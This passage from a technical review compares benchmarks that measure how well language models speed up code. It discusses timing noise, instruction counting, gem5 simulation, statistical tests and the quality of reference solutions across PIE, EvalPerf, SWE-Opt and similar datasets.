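20% + √(10,000 / c),

where c is the slower solution's cost in machine instructions. At a million instructions the threshold is 30%, and at 100 million it is 21%, so short programs need a larger difference. A problem stays in the benchmark only if its solutions form at least four groups.

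The benchmark keeps the slowest solution from each group as a reference. To score a new program, it finds the fastest group whose reference the program beats. The program's Differential Performance Score is the percentage of all solutions that are in that group or a slower one. Suppose four groups contain 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the solutions, from slowest to fastest. A program that beats the third group's reference but not the fourth's scores 40 + 30 + 20 = 90%. A second version of the score counts groups instead of solutions, so the same program scores three out of four, or 75%.

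Liu and colleagues chose this score because one very large speedup can dominate an average. In their example, a model whose code is half as fast as another model's on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one has an average speedup of 1.495×. But the score averages only over problems that the model solved, so a model that fails on most problems can still score well. A score of 100% means only that a program is in the same class as the fastest ones that open models wrote in 2024.

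ECCO, a 2024 benchmark by Waghjale and colleagues (unrelated to the ECO prompting method), runs everyone's programs in a shared cloud environment to make their times comparable. It also tests whether models can speed up code without making it incorrect, whereas PIE's mean speedup doesn't reflect lost correctness. The shared environment removes differences between research groups' computers, but not the variation between runs.

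### Counting instructions instead of seconds

EvalPerf measures a program's efficiency by the number of machine instructions it executes. Modern processors have built-in counters for this, and Linux lets ordinary programs read them. Liu and colleagues report that the count barely changes between runs, unlike running time, and that reading it has much less overhead than using an architecture simulator. Their comparison is with simulators in general and doesn't mention gem5. COFFE, a 2025 benchmark by Peng and colleagues, also measures efficiency in CPU instructions.

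Counting instructions on a real processor is much faster than simulating the programs in gem5. PIE's test set needs roughly 100,000 runs for one version of each program. If a run takes 10 milliseconds on average, a single core can finish them all in about 17 minutes.

Two programs can execute the same number of instructions and take very different times. Suppose a C++ program adds up 10 million numbers in a table, using five instructions per number. It can go through the table row by row, in the order the numbers are stored in memory, or column by column, jumping to a distant part of memory at every step. The example assumes a 3 GHz processor that executes two instructions per cycle and waits 100 cycles whenever a number isn't in the cache.

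| | Row by row | Column by column |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 50 million | 50 million |
| Cycles spent executing them | 25 million | 25 million |
| Cycles spent waiting for memory | almost none | 1,000 million |
| Running time | 8 ms | 342 ms |

Changing the order makes the program about 41 times faster, but the speedup measured by instruction count is exactly 1.0×. gem5 would show most of the gain because it simulates the caches.

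Counting instructions can also make a faster program look slower. A division takes much longer than an addition, so an edit that replaces one division instruction with three quick instructions can save time while raising the count.

Instruction counts should be a good proxy for running time for many of the edits in PIE, since removing a sort, shortening a loop or replacing `cin` with `scanf` reduces both. The counts are less reliable for changes to data structures, where much of the gain can come from better use of the cache. They probably track time more closely in Python than in C++, because the interpreter executes many instructions for each simple step of the program.

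### Timing PIE's Python programs again

In *FasterPy*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a method of the same name for speeding up Python code, using the Python part of PIE's first release. They first rewrote PIE's timing program because it starts a new process for every run, which is slow, and measures time from outside the process, so each result includes Python's startup time.

The new timing program starts one process and keeps it running. This process receives each piece of code with its input, runs it in a separate thread, and collects the output in memory. To measure the runtime, Wu's team inserts into the code one line that reads the time before the first statement and another that reads it after the last.

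To compare the two timing programs, the team used the faster human solutions from 752 test pairs that still ran correctly on a current system. It timed all of them three times with each program, in a new random order each time. The average standard deviation fell from 0.173 to 0.092 milliseconds. The team also checked whether repeated measurements ranked the solutions in the same order, using Kendall's τ:

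τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

C is the number of pairs of solutions that two measurements put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. The old program scored −0.05, and the new one scored 0.98.

The change in τ is surprisingly large, because halving the scatter would not normally turn a random order into a nearly perfect one. It could if most solutions run for a tiny fraction of a millisecond, so that variation in start-up time hid the differences between them. But these solutions average about 3 milliseconds, so some must run much longer and should have ranked consistently even under the old program. A mistake in rematching the solutions after the shuffle would also give a τ near zero. The lower scatter is therefore better evidence for the new program than the change in τ.

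Keeping one process running may also hide some real speedups, because Python loads a library only once per process. In the Codex edit described earlier, nearly all of the speedup came from no longer loading NumPy. Wu and colleagues run every test four times in the same process and discard the first run, so unless they clear loaded libraries between runs, loading NumPy adds almost no time to the runs that count. The edit would still save time for someone who starts the program afresh each time.

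### Are the reference solutions really faster?

Many benchmarks include a standard solution and an optimized one for each problem, to show that the problem can be solved faster. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, tested whether the optimized solutions are faster. For 1,538 Python problems from four benchmarks, they ran each solution 30 times on the benchmarks' own tests, one problem at a time on an otherwise idle desktop computer.

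A one-sided Mann-Whitney test compared the two sets of times. The test ranks all 60 times together, so one very slow run has little effect, and it doesn't assume a normal distribution. An optimized solution counted as faster if p was below 0.05. It didn't count if it failed tests that the standard solution passed or if a run timed out.

| Benchmark | Problems | Runs per program in the original benchmark | Optimized solution significantly faster |
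|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 1 | 56 (5.6%) |
| Enamel | 164 | 6 | 11 (6.7%) |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 5 | 16 (13.6%) |
| Mercury | 256 | 1 | 11 (4.3%) |
| All four | 1,538 | | 94 (6.1%) |

Le and colleagues also measured how completely the two sets of times separate, and 92 of the 94 cases passed the usual threshold for a large effect. With 30 runs each, two equally fast programs would pass it less than once in 1,000 comparisons. Nearly all of the 92 differences are therefore probably real, even though 94 is only slightly more than the 77 cases (5% of 1,538) expected by chance.

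If the two solutions in each remaining pair had been equally fast, roughly 70 pairs should have passed the test by chance, with small or medium effects, but only two did. Many of the supposedly optimized solutions must therefore have been slower than the standard ones or have failed to run properly.

Two members of the team examined 308 of the 1,444 problems without a significant difference in speed. In 84, the optimized solution contained only changes that shouldn't affect speed, such as new variable names or reordered conditions. In 15, the two solutions were identical. The other 209 had a better algorithm or data structure, but the tests were too small to show it. Two language models sorted the remaining 1,136 problems and found such improvements in about three quarters of them.

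One Enamel problem is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard solution tries every combination of three, while the optimized one goes through pairs and records the third number that would bring each pair's sum to zero. The longest list in the tests has six numbers. If no three of them add up to zero, the standard solution tries 20 combinations and the optimized one takes 14 steps. For 1,000 numbers, the figures would be 166 million and about half a million.

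The 13.6% result for EvalPerf may not describe the benchmark used as its developers intended. Le's team cites as an example an EvalPerf problem whose tests contain only small lists, but EvalPerf's developers had enlarged their inputs until some solution took 20 seconds or ran out of memory. The audit may have used the benchmark's correctness tests instead of these enlarged inputs. It also measured time, while EvalPerf counts instructions.

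The team then built a system to write better tests. One language-model agent writes inputs meant to make inefficient code run longer, another diagnoses tests that fail, and a third repairs them. The system produces up to ten working tests per problem. After setting aside the 99 problems with no meaningful change, the team applied the system to the remaining 1,345.

| Tests | 209 problems with improvements confirmed by hand | All 1,345 problems |
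|---|---|---|
| New system with DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94 (45.0%) | 323 (24.0%) |
| New system with GPT-4o | 102 (48.8%) | 342 (25.4%) |
| COFFE's test generator with DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4 (1.9%) | 27 (2.0%) |
| COFFE's test generator with GPT-4o | 1 (0.5%) | 6 (0.4%) |

The figures are the number of problems whose optimized solution became significantly faster. In one case, the original tests used texts of at most ten letters and the new ones used texts of a million. Even so, the new tests missed more than half of the improvements that people had confirmed. They are also designed to find inputs on which the standard solution performs badly, so they can show that an improvement exists but not how much it helps on typical inputs.

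Better tests also changed the models' results. With the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly beat the standard solution on 150 of the 1,538 problems, GPT-4o-mini on 96 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 80. With the tests that GPT-4o helped write, those numbers rose to 698, 402 and 262. The models ranked in the same order, but the gaps between them were much larger.

Le and colleagues didn't include PIE in their audit. Its pairs should do better on such a test, at least in gem5, because each pair had to show a 10% gain there to enter the dataset. Auditing PIE's pairs the same way would provide some of the missing evidence about real processors.

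### Patches from real software

Ho, Etemadi and Su (2026) wrote *CppPerf* partly because PIE, which they call the only widely used performance benchmark for C++, consists of contest programs. Their dataset contains 347 changes that programmers made to speed up 42 open-source C++ projects. The median change affects 28 lines, and 39% involve more than one file.

The team searched 65,942 changes from GitHub projects with at least 300 stars. Simple rules, such as a limit of 20 files, left 25,715. Small language models read the programmers' descriptions, and sometimes the code, and picked out 1,120 changes that seemed meant to improve speed. The team could build the project and pass its tests both before and after the change for 493 of these, then removed 146 more after checking by hand.

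Only 35 of the 347 changes make a test run measurably faster, by at least 5% over 30 timed runs. The projects' programmers wrote most of the tests to check correctness, and many don't run the code that became faster. For the other 312 changes, the benchmark can show that a new patch breaks nothing, but it can't show that the patch makes the code faster.

When Ho and colleagues tested a coding agent, OpenHands with the small model GPT-5 mini, they therefore judged its patches by reading them. The agent received the original code, the programmer's description of the change and the names of the files to edit. In 47 cases (13.5%) it made essentially the same change as the programmer. In another 101 it changed the right code in a different way, and in 199 it did neither. The 13.5% isn't comparable with PIE's percent optimized, because nobody measured the speed of the agent's patches. Some of the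 101 alternative patches may be as fast as the programmer's, or faster.

In *SWE-Opt*, Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026) cite PIE only as a way of training models. Their benchmark has 102 improvements to the Python data analysis libraries pandas, scikit-learn and xarray. For each improvement, they wrote a speed test that runs with several settings, typically six, such as different amounts of data. They measure running time and both peak and average memory use. PIE ignores memory, so a program that becomes faster by storing a huge table of results is not penalized for the memory it uses unless the table also slows it down.

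The benchmark adapts its measurements to the noise. It starts fresh containers (isolated copies of the software environment), lets the code warm up, and repeats the test until the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average is at most 10% of the average, or until it reaches a limit on time or repetitions. A change in running time counts only if it is at least twice the width of the widest interval measured before or after the edit. For example, if the widest interval is 4% of the average, the running time has to change by at least 8%. PIE's fixed 10% threshold makes sense in a simulator without noise, but on a real machine it can be too strict for programs with steady running times and too lenient for programs whose running times vary a lot.

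To combine the settings of one test, Sarıkayak and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to poor results. If an edit makes the code ten times faster with one setting and half as fast with another, the ordinary average is 5.25×, but the harmonic mean is

2 / (1/10 + 1/0.5) = 0.95×,

so the edit counts as a slight loss. Averages over different tasks are ordinary ones.

The table compares a single attempt, in which the model received the files that needed changing, with an agent that could explore the project and run commands for up to 50 steps.

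| Model and setting | Passes correctness tests | Detectable change in time | Average speedup where detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single attempt | 79.4% | 3.9% | 0.69× |
| GPT-5.2, agent | 85.3% | 14.7% | 1.18× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single attempt | 72.5% | 2.0% | 6.67× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent | 84.3% | 14.7% | 25.29× |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, single attempt | 50.0% | 12.7% | 1.27× |
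| Gemini 3.1 Flash, agent | 94.1% | 17.6% | 1.29× |
| Human programmers | | 93.1% | 15.48× |

Sarıkayak and colleagues conclude that working as an agent made the models' patches more correct but not faster. Their figures are more favourable to agents than this conclusion suggests, as the share of tasks with a detectable change rose from 2.0% to 14.7% for Claude and from 3.9% to 14.7% for GPT-5.2. Claude's average speedup of 25.29× covers only 15 tasks. If 14 of them averaged 1.2×, the last would need a speedup of about 360×.

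The human programmers also had an advantage because the benchmark includes only changes that a project had labelled and announced as improvements, and the team designed each speed test to show the improvement. As with PIE's human average, this selection leaves out people's failed attempts.

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfCodeBench*, chose a middle way between contest programs and whole projects. They took ideas and code from high-performance software, such as compression libraries and databases, and made 1,854 small tasks that run on their own. More than half are in C++, and about 7% are for graphics processors, which PIE doesn't cover. Each task has a slow version and an expert's fast one. A correct program's score is the share of the gap between them that it closes:

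(T_slow − t) / (T_slow − T_expert),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the slow version takes 10 seconds, the expert's 2 and the model's 4, the score is 6/8, or 75%. This is Mercury's formula with two chosen programs in place of the slowest and fastest human solutions, so an unusually slow solution can't stretch the scale.

GPT-5.4 wrote a correct program for 71.3% of the tasks and beat the slow version on 66.7%. GPT-5 had the highest share of programs at least as fast as the expert's, at 61.6% of what Jing and colleagues call comparable tasks. These can't be all the tasks, because any program that matches the expert's also beats the slow version, and GPT-5 beat the slow version on only 59.6% of the full set. If the comparable tasks are the ones each model got right, GPT-5 matched the experts on about 38% of the full set and GPT-5.4 on about 37%. On graphics processors, an average of only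 10.5% of the programs from six of the stronger models were correct.

Many tasks are variants of the same template, with different input sizes or other settings. The team limited the number of variants, but skill at one kind of task can still count many times, as it does in PIE. For some tasks, the team wrote the slow or the fast version itself, so the gap between the two doesn't always reflect what happened in a real project.

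All three benchmarks tested models from early 2026 or before, so the scores are probably out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

### Why whole projects rarely run in gem5

Simulation would remove the noise from these tests too, but it would take too long. SWE-Opt has about 700 combinations of task and setting. If each took 0.3 seconds to run normally, simulating one version of every task at Bruce's estimate of gem5's speed would take about eight months on one processor core, not counting the time Python needs to start and load the libraries.

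Large software also depends on more of the computer. A contest program reads text, calculates and prints, while a database or data-analysis library may open files, start several threads and load dozens of other libraries. In application-only mode, gem5 would have to imitate every operating-system service this software uses. Researchers could instead simulate all of Linux, but they would have to install each project's dependencies and prepare a new saved state for every version of every project.

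A simulated processor also leaves out some causes of slowness in real software, such as waiting for a disk or a network. Those waits depend on devices that PIE's Skylake settings don't describe and that would need their own models.

### Gains and losses compared with simulation

A spurious speedup can come from noise or from a gap in the tests, and most of the changes in later benchmarks help with only one of these problems.

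| Change | Cost | Repeatability | Realism | Spurious speedups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring between known solutions | Low, once someone has timed the solutions | No better than the timing behind it | Still short programs | Limits the effect of a false gain but doesn't detect it |
| Larger inputs | Seconds per run | Better, since noise is a smaller part of the time | Closer to the cases where speed matters | Can expose arrays that are too small |
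| Instruction counts | Close to normal running time | Nearly exact | Ignores waiting for memory | Removes lucky timings but not gaps in the tests |
| Repeated timing with statistics | Often 30 runs or more | Good on a quiet machine | Includes real caches and the operating system | Rejects most noise but not gaps in the tests |
| Code from real projects | Much work to build each project | Depends on the timing method | Highest | Weak where tests don't use the changed code |

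Timing a program thirty times doesn't reveal that the model has made an array too small for some valid inputs. The program is faster on every test, so the speedup will be statistically significant. gem5 doesn't detect the error either. Testing with inputs as large as the problem allows would catch many of these cases, but such inputs are often too slow to simulate.

Research groups could combine the methods. For each of PIE's 978 test programs, they could check correctness on the largest allowed inputs with an ordinary processor, use instruction counts to choose among a model's eight versions, and time only the chosen one. Running the old and new programs 30 times each would take 58,680 runs, or about 16 hours on a single quiet machine at one second per run. Selecting by instruction count would reject some good edits whose gains come from the cache, but errors in the counts could no longer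 inflate the final score, because it would come from a real processor.
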